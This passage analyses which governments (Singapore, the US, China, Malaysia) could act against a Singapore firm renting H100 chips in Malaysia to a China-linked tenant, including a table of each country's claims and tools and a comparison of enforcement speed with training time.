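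| Singapore | The operator is its company | Search the head office, question the directors, fine or prosecute the company |
| United States | Protection of its security, and the disputed ground of American technology | Refuse licences, penalise American suppliers, put the operator on the Entity List |
| China | The parent is its company, and any engineers in Shanghai are on its territory | Question the parent and its engineers, freeze assets in China, forbid compliance with the US rule |

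BIS has a rule against the rental but cannot enter the building to enforce it. Malaysian officials can, but as of early December 2026 Malaysia apparently has no law against the rental. It could pass one, since it has an undisputed right to regulate what happens on its territory, or it could decide that the business matters more than good relations with Washington. Singapore could in principle forbid its companies to rent chips to such customers anywhere, but so far it has acted only against dishonesty and breaches of its own customs rules.

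Until one of them acts, the Singapore company's main risk is being unable to buy more American chips. That matters a great deal if it plans to expand, but much less if it intends to run its present chips until they wear out.

The host country can also act faster than BIS, which took 17 months to list Megaspeed after Nvidia had cut it off. Training a large model on 800 H100s could take only about six months. Malaysian officials with a court order could stop the training in an afternoon, although the tenant might already have copied a half-trained version of the model to Shanghai.
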